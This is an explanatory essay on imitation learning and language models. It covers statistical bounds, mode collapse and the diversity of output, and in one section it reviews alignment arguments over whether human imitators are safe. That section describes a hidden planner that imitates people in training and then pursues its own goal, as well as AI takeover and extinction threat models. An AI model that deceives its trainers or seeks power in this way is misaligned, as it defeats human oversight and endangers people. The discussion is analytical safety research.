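Nobody knows *a* for human life, but we can estimate how much a particular record leaves out. The missing mass is the probability that the next example will be something that isn't in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If a café has recorded 10,000 lunch orders and 800 of them appear only once, the next order has an estimated 8% chance of being new. A machine that could only repeat orders from the record would therefore miss about 8% of the time.

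*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − γ, a sample of N items puts the estimate within

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the true missing mass. For the café and γ = 0.05, that is about 5 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. With a million orders the margin would be about half a point. The bound holds however the orders are distributed, as long as they are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change.

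People who keep inventing break that last condition. In Simon's process with a = 0.05, 5% of acts are new, but acts that have occurred only once make up about 2.6% of a long record. The Good–Turing estimate equals that share, so it is about half the true rate. The estimate would also be too low for a café whose customers kept thinking of new sandwiches.

The estimate gives the size of the gap but not what is in it, and a model can fill some gaps more easily than others. A model that has seen orders for cheese with ham and cheese with tomato can probably produce an order for ham with tomato. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the estimate to arbitrary facts, which have no such pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, however well it generalises.

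### Steering between two good choices

An imitator can do something no person would do, even when its training record contains every action people take. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of drivers who pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A machine trained on their steering drives straight into the obstacle.

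Suppose half the drivers steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right. Many systems learn by minimising the squared difference between the predicted angle and the recorded one. If such a system predicts an angle of s degrees, its average squared error is ½(s − 20)² + ½(s + 20)², which equals s² + 400. The error is therefore 400 for driving straight ahead and 800 for steering 20 degrees either way. The single prediction that minimises average squared error is always the average of the recorded actions, even if no driver took that action.

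This doesn't contradict the result about the ideal imitator, because the model here isn't flexible enough to be one. Minimising squared error is the same as minimising the usual loss with a model that can represent only one bell curve of fixed width. When the data have two humps, the best-fitting curve is centred between them.

Ke and colleagues propose minimising the divergence from the machine to the people. Driving into the obstacle then incurs a huge penalty, because no driver did it, while ignoring one side incurs only a small one, so the machine settles on left or right and sticks to it. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also recommends this direction because it is safer, although the result may be less varied than the expert's behaviour. This works for avoiding an obstacle, but it would be a poor way to imitate how people choose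 what to read, because the machine might leave out the choices of half of them.

The other solution is to use a model that can represent several humps. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes several such models, including mixtures of bell curves and models that learn to score each possible action. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an action is left. Different noise can lead to different actions, so the same policy sometimes goes left and sometimes right. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) applies diffusion to self-driving cars. It adds ordinary cloning during training but leaves it out when the car drives, so that the car can still choose among several good actions.

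Developers can also divide the possible actions into a limited number of options and have the machine learn a probability for each. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that with too few options, an important action may be missing, and with too many, learning becomes difficult. It also notes that if the machine chooses each part of an action separately, the parts may not fit together. Suppose half the drivers brake and go left, and the other half accelerate and go right. A machine that picked the pedal and the direction independently would accelerate to the left a quarter of the time, though no driver did.

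Language models choose among separate tokens, so they can give "left" and "right" half the probability each without having to produce a word in between. Literal averaging is mainly a problem for systems that output quantities, such as steering angles.

### Small errors in long tasks

An imitator learns from situations the demonstrator got into. A mistake may put it in a situation the demonstrator never faced, where it has no examples to follow and may make more mistakes. If a car trained on recordings of a good driver drifts towards the verge, it has to steer back, but the recordings may not include any drifting.

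In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how quickly an imitator's mistakes can add up. If an imitator has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and does everything wrong after its first one, it will get about 0.05 steps wrong on average in a task of 10 steps and about 4.9 in a task of 100, nearly ninety times as many for a task ten times as long. In this worst case, where the imitator can never recover, the number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length when the error rate is small. If the imitator can recover, or if the demonstrator shows it what to do in the situations it has got itself into, the number may grow only in proportion to the length.

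Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning can do much better than this if it uses the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use. Suppose there are M possible rules the demonstrator might be following and the developers have n complete demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

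8R ln(2M/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward available. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million possible rules, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R, whether each demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step earns its own reward, R itself grows with the length, so the shortfall can grow in proportion to it but not to its square.

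The older argument multiplied the average error per step by the number of steps to get the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the imitator leaves the demonstrator's path at any point in the run. The two face the same situations until they first disagree, so the demonstrator's runs alone are enough to work out this chance. After that, the imitator can lose at most R.

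The bound has three main conditions. The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the true rule is among the M possibilities, and the number of possibilities doesn't grow with the length of the task. Christiano's robot violates the second condition, since none of the rules it can follow would have it stack blocks quickly. The third is reasonable for a language model, which uses the same network for every token. Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After adjusting for the size of the reward, they found that longer tasks didn't increase the shortfall. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

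People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, which makes them harder to imitate. The gap between the imitator's performance and the demonstrator's can then shrink with only the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, rather than the twice as many needed when the demonstrator is consistent. When every step earns a reward, the number needed can grow with the square of the task's length. In the worst case, no method of imitation avoids this, even if the imitator can ask the demonstrator questions.

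The extra difficulty comes only from variation that affects the results, and it is large when some of a person's choices work out much better than others. If passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right, drivers who do both are almost as easy to learn from as drivers who always go left, at least for a machine that only has to avoid the obstacle.

Foster and colleagues also prove a finite-data version of the result about the ideal imitator. If the true rule is among the M possibilities, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions of whole runs is at most 2 ln(M/δ)/n. The bound also holds for varied demonstrators, so under these assumptions an imitator can learn both the separate choices and how they go together over a long task.

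### Can a machine be both accurate and varied?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked what an imitator can do without frequencies to learn from. In their game, an opponent picks a secret language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known list of candidates. The opponent reveals its strings one by one, in any order, but must eventually reveal each of them. After each string, a generator has to produce a string from the same language that the opponent hasn't revealed. The generator can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but it isn't told whether its own guesses are right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that there is an algorithm that always reaches a point after which it makes no more mistakes. There can be infinitely many candidates, as long as they can be put in a numbered list, and the algorithm can use any amount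 of computing power.

Success is easier than it sounds, because the generator doesn't have to identify the language. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, including negative ones, and the language is either all of them or all those from some starting point upwards. If the generator has been shown every number from −50 to 1,000, the language could start at −50 or have no starting point. Either way, 1,001 is in the language, so a generator that only counts upwards from the highest number it has been shown will never be wrong. But if the language is all the whole numbers, that generator will never produce any number below the lowest it has been shown.

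Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed a similar problem with their general algorithm. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes the algorithm as producing invalid strings at first and an ever smaller part of the language later. The early errors are like a language model's hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, and the later narrowing is like mode collapse.

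Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that the trade-off is unavoidable for most interesting lists of candidates. In their version, the examples are independent random draws from a distribution that gives every string in the language some probability, and the generator must be able to produce every unseen string in the language and nothing else. No generator that writes one token at a time can reliably do this unless the examples would eventually be enough to identify the language, which they wouldn't be for most lists. In the game with whole numbers, a generator that covered everything would have to risk producing −51.

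The two requirements correspond to the two directions of the KL divergence. The divergence from the language to the generator is infinite if the generator leaves out any string in the language, and the divergence in the other direction is infinite if it produces a string outside the language. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator can't always keep both finite. Allowing it to miss a finite number of strings doesn't help if the set of strings it can produce must eventually stop changing.

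But their definition of breadth is very strict. It concerns everything the generator could produce at a given moment. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei instead counted what the generator produces over the whole game. They put the strings of the language in a fixed order, such as by importance, and asked what fraction of the first n strings the generator ever produces, as n grows. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), their first algorithm guaranteed at least an eighth. They later raised this to a half, for any list of candidate languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

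No generator can guarantee more than half of the strings, because the generator and its opponent each name one string per turn, and the generator gets no credit for repeating the opponent's. This holds even for a generator that knows the language. If the generator named three strings per turn, the limit would be three quarters. In the game with whole numbers, a generator can gain breadth by returning to numbers it had avoided. Once the opponent reveals −70, for example, every number above it is safe to name.

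An average can still hide large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, describe a set that contains every positive whole number except a run of k + 1 numbers starting at each 2ᵏ. Only about 200 of the first million numbers are missing, and the missing fraction shrinks towards zero as the range grows, but the gaps get longer without limit. If nearby numbers stood for similar texts, a generator with gaps like these could look nearly perfect on average and still produce nothing on some large topic.

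Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measured breadth in every large region of the language, and the guarantee no longer held. For some lists of candidates, any generator that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), they worked out the best possible local coverage when the strings lie along a line. It ranges from zero to a half, depending on the candidates, and a single generator can achieve the best value for all of them. When strings differ in two or more respects, such as topic and style, there may be no single best generator, because improving coverage of one possible language can worsen coverage of another. Somebody then has to choose which language to favour.

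Real language models never stop making mistakes, and *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies generators that may keep making them at a limited rate. Some collections of languages that are too large to put in a numbered list can be generated only if the generator keeps making mistakes forever, though the mistakes can become so rare that their share of its output falls to zero. But allowing mistakes doesn't always increase variety. For one collection, a generator can avoid mistakes only by covering a vanishing share of the language, and allowing mistakes at any rate doesn't guarantee a larger share.

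All these theorems concern the worst case over an infinite game, so they don't predict how much variety an actual model will lose. Most of them also don't account for how often people use each string. A generator that misses half a language might miss only sentences nobody would want, or it might miss the best ones. Developers can learn a great deal from frequencies about which continuations people prefer, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan see no reason not to use them.

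Kalavasis and colleagues found that, for every numbered list, a generator can achieve both accuracy and full breadth if it also sees examples of strings that are not in the language. In the game with whole numbers, being told that −51 is wrong would settle where the language starts. They suggest that the feedback developers give in post-training could supply such examples, though in practice post-training often makes a model's output less varied. Records of human behaviour rarely contain negative examples. An act missing from the record may be a mistake that people avoid or a good idea that nobody has had yet.

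## Arguments in alignment theory about what a human imitator could do

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want and to keep very capable ones from causing disasters. An AI that did only what a person would do looks safe, because very few people would want to cause a disaster. But a safe system protects people only if they use it instead of a dangerous one. If these imitators could do much less than systems trained by reinforcement learning (RL), companies would build the RL systems anyway.

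Researchers have therefore argued about whether a good imitator would be safe and how much it could do. In 2016, Christiano thought imitation might stop working at larger scale, but he did not expect it to become dangerous.

### Would an imitator be safe?

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, has proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer. The computer shows them pictures, videos and files, and they respond by typing. A machine learns to predict what they will type. Developers could then run many copies of the imitated household, each running much faster than human thought, and have them write code or watch for anyone building a dangerous AI. In one version, the machine keeps learning while it works. It passes a decision to the real household whenever it estimates that it would learn a lot from their choice, and otherwise does what it predicts they would do.

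Even this simple plan is hard to carry out well. Suppose the machine is unsure whether the household thinks it is sunny. If the machine guesses again for each answer, it might say that the weather is good and a minute later that it is bad. Each answer would have the right probability, but no household would give both. Cohen proposes choosing a series of answers together, so that they all rest on the same guess.

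Another difficulty is that real people can't read everything a much faster copy has done, so when they step in, they have to rely on notes and a sample of recent actions. The copy would therefore learn to act like someone who has forgotten most of what they were doing.

A dangerous RL system might also arrive before a human imitator, because it needs to model people only as closely as its goal requires, while an imitator may have to reproduce habits and slips unrelated to the task. Cohen answered that taking over the world would require a very good model of how people think strategically, so an RL system would gain less from modeling people selectively than it seems.

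Cohen and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind later made a case for safety in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anybody. Since training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, they argue that anyone who expects it to kill people has to explain carefully how the training would fail.

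This argument is most convincing for a single imitator in an ordinary job. One reason nobody has gained total control is that nobody has had the chance, and a million fast copies of one person might have that chance. Those copies would still be unlikely to want everyone dead, so the argument is stronger evidence against extinction than against a seizure of power.

It also assumes that the machine imitates people well in the situations that matter. As with the machine that says "purple" 1% of the time, ordinary training penalises rare inhuman acts only lightly. If one action in a million is something no person would do, a system that takes a billion actions will take about a thousand of these. Most would be harmless nonsense, but they would be dangerous if something inside the system steered them towards a goal. Most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut describe a way this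 could happen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argues that a machine that can simulate people making plans must contain some ability to plan, and that this part of it might find that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only produces a plan. It might work out which emails would get a batch of computers made, but the computers won't be made unless something sends the emails.

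Another argument is that a hidden planner could imitate people during training, so that training doesn't change it, and then pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that this planner's only job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should tend to replace the planner with something simpler. They admit that this reply depends on how developers build the network.

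If a model trained only to imitate people passed ordinary tests and then pursued a goal that nobody in its data had, that would be strong evidence against Cohen and Hutter's argument. Misbehaviour by current chatbots is weaker evidence because developers have also trained them with RL, and Cohen and Hutter think that sufficiently competent RL systems that plan far ahead could cause extinction.

### Human planning with the wrong goal

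David Krueger described a subtler way for imitation to go wrong in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make plans, so a machine that imitates their decisions well has probably learned something like their planning, but is unlikely to have learned it exactly. A person may plan only a certain time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the machine may learn to plan without those limits.

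Suppose a shopkeeper orders whatever will earn the most over the next month. A machine trained on her orders might learn this rule, or it might learn to order whatever will earn the most over all time. The two rules could give the same order on nearly every day in her records. They would differ if the machine could drive every rival out of business for good by losing money this month.

Cohen and Hutter reply that people never plan in this unlimited way, and that even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world just to be sure of success. A model has to fit all its data. Krueger's worry requires a model in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few, which is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. An AI clever enough to take over the world should also be able to notice how people differ from perfect planners.

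That reply works best for a machine that has finished training. Krueger has suggested that the danger may arise during training, because neural networks seem to learn some general ideas suddenly and refine them later. A network might learn to plan before it learns how limited human planning is.

Experimenters could check whether this happens by training networks to imitate a simulated player that looks only five moves ahead, and testing them throughout training in positions where looking further ahead would lead to a different move. Krueger's worry would be much more serious if the networks regularly looked too far ahead before settling on five moves. Krueger is quite uncertain how much the problem matters, and notes that mistakes in imitating a person may be relatively harmless.

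### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that nothing in the task of predicting human writing limits a model to the writers' abilities. To write the line "2021, 43, 47", a person can choose the primes 43 and 47 and multiply them. A model that has read only "2021" has to factor it to predict the rest, which is harder. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy but factoring is extremely difficult.

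Ordinary text can be hard to predict for similar reasons. To predict the results section of a paper, a model has to predict the outcome of an experiment that the scientists could simply run. It has only a fixed number of steps to predict each word of an essay that may have taken its author days to write. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting a mistake may require knowing both the right answer and the person's weaknesses.

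So the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but this doesn't tell us how capable a real model will become. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before choosing yours. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who wins a third of the time has done no better than chance.

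Jan Kulveit, another researcher who replied, thinks that models with limited resources would mostly not use them to predict people's random slips. The easiest way to predict a systematic mistake may be to go through the same steps that led the person to make it. In that case, the model would think somewhat like the person.

A commenter called titotal argued that a model trained only on human games would learn to play human chess and would lose badly to a program built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that some game records name the winner before listing the moves, so a model trained to predict them well enough could produce superhuman moves for White if told that White wins.

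A model can also beat the people it imitates by giving up some of their variety. Suppose in every position 60% of players find the best move and the rest make various mistakes. A perfect imitator finds the best move 60% of the time, but a model that always chooses the most common move finds it every time. This doesn't work in positions where most players make the same mistake.

Christiano also asks whether a model's most useful thinking happens in the computation it uses to predict a person's words, or in the predicted words themselves. To find out, developers could ask a model how a news story will turn out, and separately ask it to write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If the written reasoning leads to better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying the way people think. He expected each method to be better in some respects, but thought copied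 reasoning would be more useful for most economically relevant work.

According to a 2024 review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the question of what a model trained only on human text could do is academic, because developers now use so many other kinds of training. But developers still start with a model that predicts text, so it matters how much of the finished model's ability comes from that stage.

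### Where a model's competence comes from

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how brains learn, writes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that when a current language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that people would do the same in similar circumstances. He attributes the other 1% to post-training.

Byrnes bases the 99% figure partly on numbers he calls "somewhat-made-up". An untrained model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof. Text prediction might raise this to 0.1%, training on human or AI ratings to 1%, and RL on answers that a computer can check to 30%. Byrnes measures improvement on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally. Going from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% takes 47 tenfold increases, and going from there to 30% takes about 2.5 more. With these numbers, text prediction therefore accounts for 95% of the improvement, not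 99%.

Even the 95% depends heavily on where the count starts. A longer proof is less likely to appear by chance, so it makes text prediction look more important even if post-training helps just as much. Someone who needs the proof might prefer to compare success rates directly. In this example, post-training raises the model's success rate from one in a thousand, which is of little use to her, to three in ten, which is very useful.

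Byrnes also argues that post-training changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, much less than text prediction does. RL can use a lot of computing power, but he thinks most of it goes into producing attempts and relatively little into changing the weights. He accepts that his rule of thumb may fail as RL grows. Developers could test it by applying the same RL to models trained on different amounts of human text. If the finished models were almost equally capable, imitation would matter much less than Byrnes thinks.

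Byrnes believes that people copy one another in a completely different way from language models. When a model in training sees that the next letter is "a", training makes it more likely to write "a" in that context, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. A person who watches someone skateboard learns what skateboarding looks like, but watching doesn't by itself make her skateboard. She will try it only if she wants to, and Byrnes traces that desire, conscious or not, to what her brain finds rewarding. She becomes more likely to start if she admires the skateboarder and less likely if she despises him.

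Much of the evidence on people fits this account. Quiz players were reluctant to press a button labelled "copy" because it felt like cheating, and parents seem to avoid names that have become too common. The finger experiments fit less well. People moved a finger slightly faster when they saw the same finger move, though they had no obvious reason to want to copy it. Byrnes could reply that past rewards built the habit. But if any unconscious motive counts as wanting to imitate, it is hard to think of a result that would prove him wrong.

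It is easier to test a narrower version of the claim, that changing what people gain by copying should change how much they copy. Paying the students in Bern for correct answers in the line experiment reduced their conformity, though most of it remained.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that people are predictors at the same level as AI, since brains predict what they will sense next. Byrnes agrees that brains make such predictions but denies that a prediction of someone else's action turns directly into an action of one's own.

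Byrnes thinks this difference explains why current models mostly seem kind. They picked up kindness from human text along with everything else. An AI that learned all its behaviour from rewards would have no such source, and he expects it to treat people as things to exploit unless its developers work out how to make it care about them.

### Learning that takes months

Even a model that could do everything a person can do today might not change as that person would. In 2026, Byrnes argued that a language model with fixed weights can't imitate continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience over days, months and years. He did not conclude that language models are stupid or could never become superhuman.

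Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error. It keeps adjusting its weights, so what it learns early helps it learn more later. Suppose another network watches a million rounds of this and learns to predict the program's moves. Developers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it play for another ten million moves. Byrnes expects the original program to keep improving if it keeps training, but he doesn't expect the imitator to discover strategies it was never shown.

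An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could imitate a system that is learning a game, because it could search through all possible programs until it found the one doing the learning. A real network has far fewer options. With its own weights fixed, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the other system's weights using only the temporary numbers it computes as it reads and writes.

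Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a man called Joe. A model might imitate Joe as he is now, or as he would be after a month of learning introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that many people have written about. But it couldn't imitate the learning itself in a way that would also work for someone who spent years building a field that wasn't in its data. This hardly matters over one minute, because people can't learn much in that time either, but it could matter a great deal over five years. A model might capture the whole range of things Joe could say this afternoon and still predict poorly what he would be like five years later.

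Byrnes imagines developers training a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask difficult questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. A reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and it may not have enough of them to work out the whole subject from the beginning each time it writes a token. A student with the same books would also be lost at first, but studying changes her brain, and after some weeks she would start to understand them.

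One reply is that the model can take notes. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. But the model reads each token it writes from the first layer up, so it can build on a conclusion it reached in the last layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore apply up to a million layers in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write itself an explanation and use it to understand eigenvectors. Developers could use RL to reward it for writing notes that help it later. The model also stores some of its internal results for each token, and these might work much like updated weights.

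Byrnes answers that the notes are just more textbook for the model to understand with the same weights and number of layers as before. He says that if the student could send her finished notes back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the subject.

Notes can also carry only limited information. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits, so 10,000 tokens can hold at most about 21 kilobytes. But this alone doesn't prove Byrnes right, because students learn from textbooks whose words fit into a megabyte or so. The disagreement is about whether a model can write explanations good enough for a model with a limited number of layers to understand in one pass.

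Another objection is that the problem comes from the design of these networks and has little to do with imitation. Byrnes agrees that his argument would apply equally to a model with fixed weights that had learned through RL. A network with a very large internal memory that it kept updating could in principle imitate another system's learning, but he doubts that training would ever produce such a network in practice, or that it would run efficiently.

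Developers could also keep updating the weights. For example, a model might write about what it learned from a long prompt and then train on that text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) suggests that continual learning through weight updates may be closer than people commonly assume. This could remove the practical limit, but Byrnes wouldn't count it as a counterexample, because the lasting improvement would come from the program that updates the weights and not from imitating people who learn.

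Continual learning could also weaken the case that imitators are safe. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues that models that keep learning may change their goals and values after release. An imitator that started with human goals might not keep them.

### Which of these predictions researchers can test

The linear algebra experiment would be expensive and hard to do properly, because the subject is used in so much of physics, statistics and computing. Nobody had tried it when Byrnes described it. A cheaper version could use an invented branch of mathematics in which each idea builds on the one before. If Byrnes is right, models with fixed weights should start to fail once enough ideas depend on one another, however many notes they take. The questions would have to require more than mechanically applying definitions, because Byrnes accepts that a model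 can follow rules it doesn't understand.

Byrnes himself has suggested another test, of whether a network trained on records of a program learning a game has learned how to learn or only how to play. Researchers could stop the records well before the program reached its best play. If the network went on to find better strategies than any in the records, as the program would have done with more training, that would be good evidence against Byrnes. In some experiments, networks trained on such records have improved faster than the program did. Byrnes compares this to someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat an opponent in a video game, then does it in five minutes. The watcher has learned how to beat that opponent, but this doesn't show that he has learned how to learn.

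Byrnes also predicts that a group of language models with fixed weights, sealed off for the equivalent of a hundred years, would not develop whole new sciences as a group of human geniuses would. This prediction is much harder to check. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which shows they can do more than repeat their training data. But a proof can be new without requiring the kind of new concepts Byrnes means.

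### Imitating a person who has help

In Christiano's method, a person works in a way the machine can copy, so the method only covers what both can do in the same way. To get past this limit, developers would have the machine imitate a person who has AI assistants.

The developers would start by training a machine to imitate a person on fairly easy tasks. The person would then take on harder tasks by handing out parts of the work to several copies of the machine. Next, the developers would train a new machine to imitate what the person did with this help, use copies of it as the new assistants, and repeat the process. If each round let the person handle a job ten times as large, three rounds would be enough for a job a thousand times as large.

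Mistakes could also build up. If a job had a thousand pieces, each with an independent 1% chance of error, it would almost never be entirely right, so the assistants would have to catch most of one another's mistakes.

The method appeals to alignment researchers because it trains the machine only to pass for the person, not to bring about results in the world. The Arbital essay points out that the person is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so an evaluator good at telling the two apart would treat a catastrophic action as evidence that the machine had chosen it. Training would therefore discourage such actions. Christiano was unsure how often the repeated rounds of training would work.

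Yudkowsky is more doubtful. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he writes that Christiano's answers to some of his objections seem to worsen other difficulties, and that he can't see a single way to fill in the details that would make the whole scheme work.

Much depends on whether people can divide a hard problem into parts that assistants can do without understanding the whole. Byrnes raises a related doubt about using weaker AIs to check stronger ones. If an AI has spent six months planning a new company, each of its decisions depends on what it has learned in that time, so a checker that saw only one decision could hardly judge it without repeating most of the work.

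Researchers could study this without AI by giving a hard problem to a series of people, each of whom has an hour and the notes left by those before. They could then compare the group's progress with that of one person who works on the problem for several weeks. The wheel experiment by Derex and colleagues is encouraging, since the wheels got faster as they passed from student to student. But the students could measure each wheel's speed, whereas someone who inherits half a mathematical proof may have no easy way to tell whether the approach will work.

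## Measurements of how varied language models' output is

An imitator with the lowest possible loss would give each answer as often as people do. Researchers test how close language models come to this by asking a model the same open-ended question many times, without telling it whom to imitate, and measuring how much its answers differ.

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that variation in a model's output is good or bad only relative to a task. Brainstorming calls for different ideas, but a model asked for the capital of France should say Paris every time. Dhingra also argues that one question can call for both sameness and variety. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs a range of treatments, but should never get a dangerous dosage.

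### Counting different answers

If we ask two people how they are, the chance that they give the same answer is the collision probability, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. For the earlier replies of "fine" (60%), "not bad" (30%) and "terrible" (10%), it is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. One divided by this is the effective number of answers, about 2.2, which is how many equally common answers would give the same chance of a match.

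The machine that answers "fine" 98% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 1% of the time has a collision probability of 0.96 and an effective number of 1.04. It can still produce all three answers, so counting distinct answers could miss almost all of the variety it has lost. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the model's collision probability by people's. For this machine, the ratio is 2.1. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than people.

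Longer answers hardly ever match word for word, so researchers usually compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that another model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts with identical lists have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. Researchers can also label the main idea of each answer and count the different ideas.

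Different measures of variety can give opposite results. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared stories by a base model with stories by a post-trained version of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, repeating each request 50 times, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two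 models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These numbers are hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same requests. Their only reference point was pairs of answers to different requests, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Two people's mottos about success would score far higher than that because they share a topic.

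Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sought a fairer comparison by measuring how similar answers to the same request are when they express different ideas. For example, one answer compared time to a river and another compared it to a thief. Among such pairs, drawn from 43 of the original models, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answers from the same model therefore tended to be more alike than answers with different ideas, but a similarity of 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

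The river metaphor comes from the best-known result in *Artificial Hivemind*. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two groups on a chart, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the comparisons in 2,150 answers from the 43 models and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in 3%. A river also appeared in 81% of the answers from 15 newer models given the same task. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, mostly because it overstated the size of the second. Time was also a favourable example for the original argument, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

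People have compared time to a river at least since Heraclitus, and might do so very often if asked for a metaphor for it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this by paying people online to answer three of the requests. They suspected that AI had written most of the answers, so they didn't use them.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. The figure would be one if each model's answers were distinct from the others', and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody knows what it would be for 25 people who had each answered 50 times.

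### One word from each of 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for single words, which can be compared by exact match instead of with embeddings. Each model received 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, which produced 78,348 usable answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. The top answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 categories, and 58% in the median category. When the models could pick any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity".

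The census also includes a human baseline for 20 categories. In earlier research, American undergraduates listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh used the first one each person gave. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. For trees, 31% of people began with oak. If the answers are independent, three people would all say oak about 3% of the time, and three AI models about 86% of the time.

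Each person gave one first answer while most models answered eight times, so Parikh also counted each model only once, using its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Models mostly gave answers that some people also gave, but they seldom or never gave many of the popular alternatives. For example, 14% of people named orange as their first fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange.

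People asked for a long list may not start with the word they would give if asked for only one. The students also all lived in one country around 2004, and a broader group would probably have been more varied, which would widen the gap. The students were less varied than the models in one category. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, because they all lived there. The models have no home country and named the United States twice in 820 answers.

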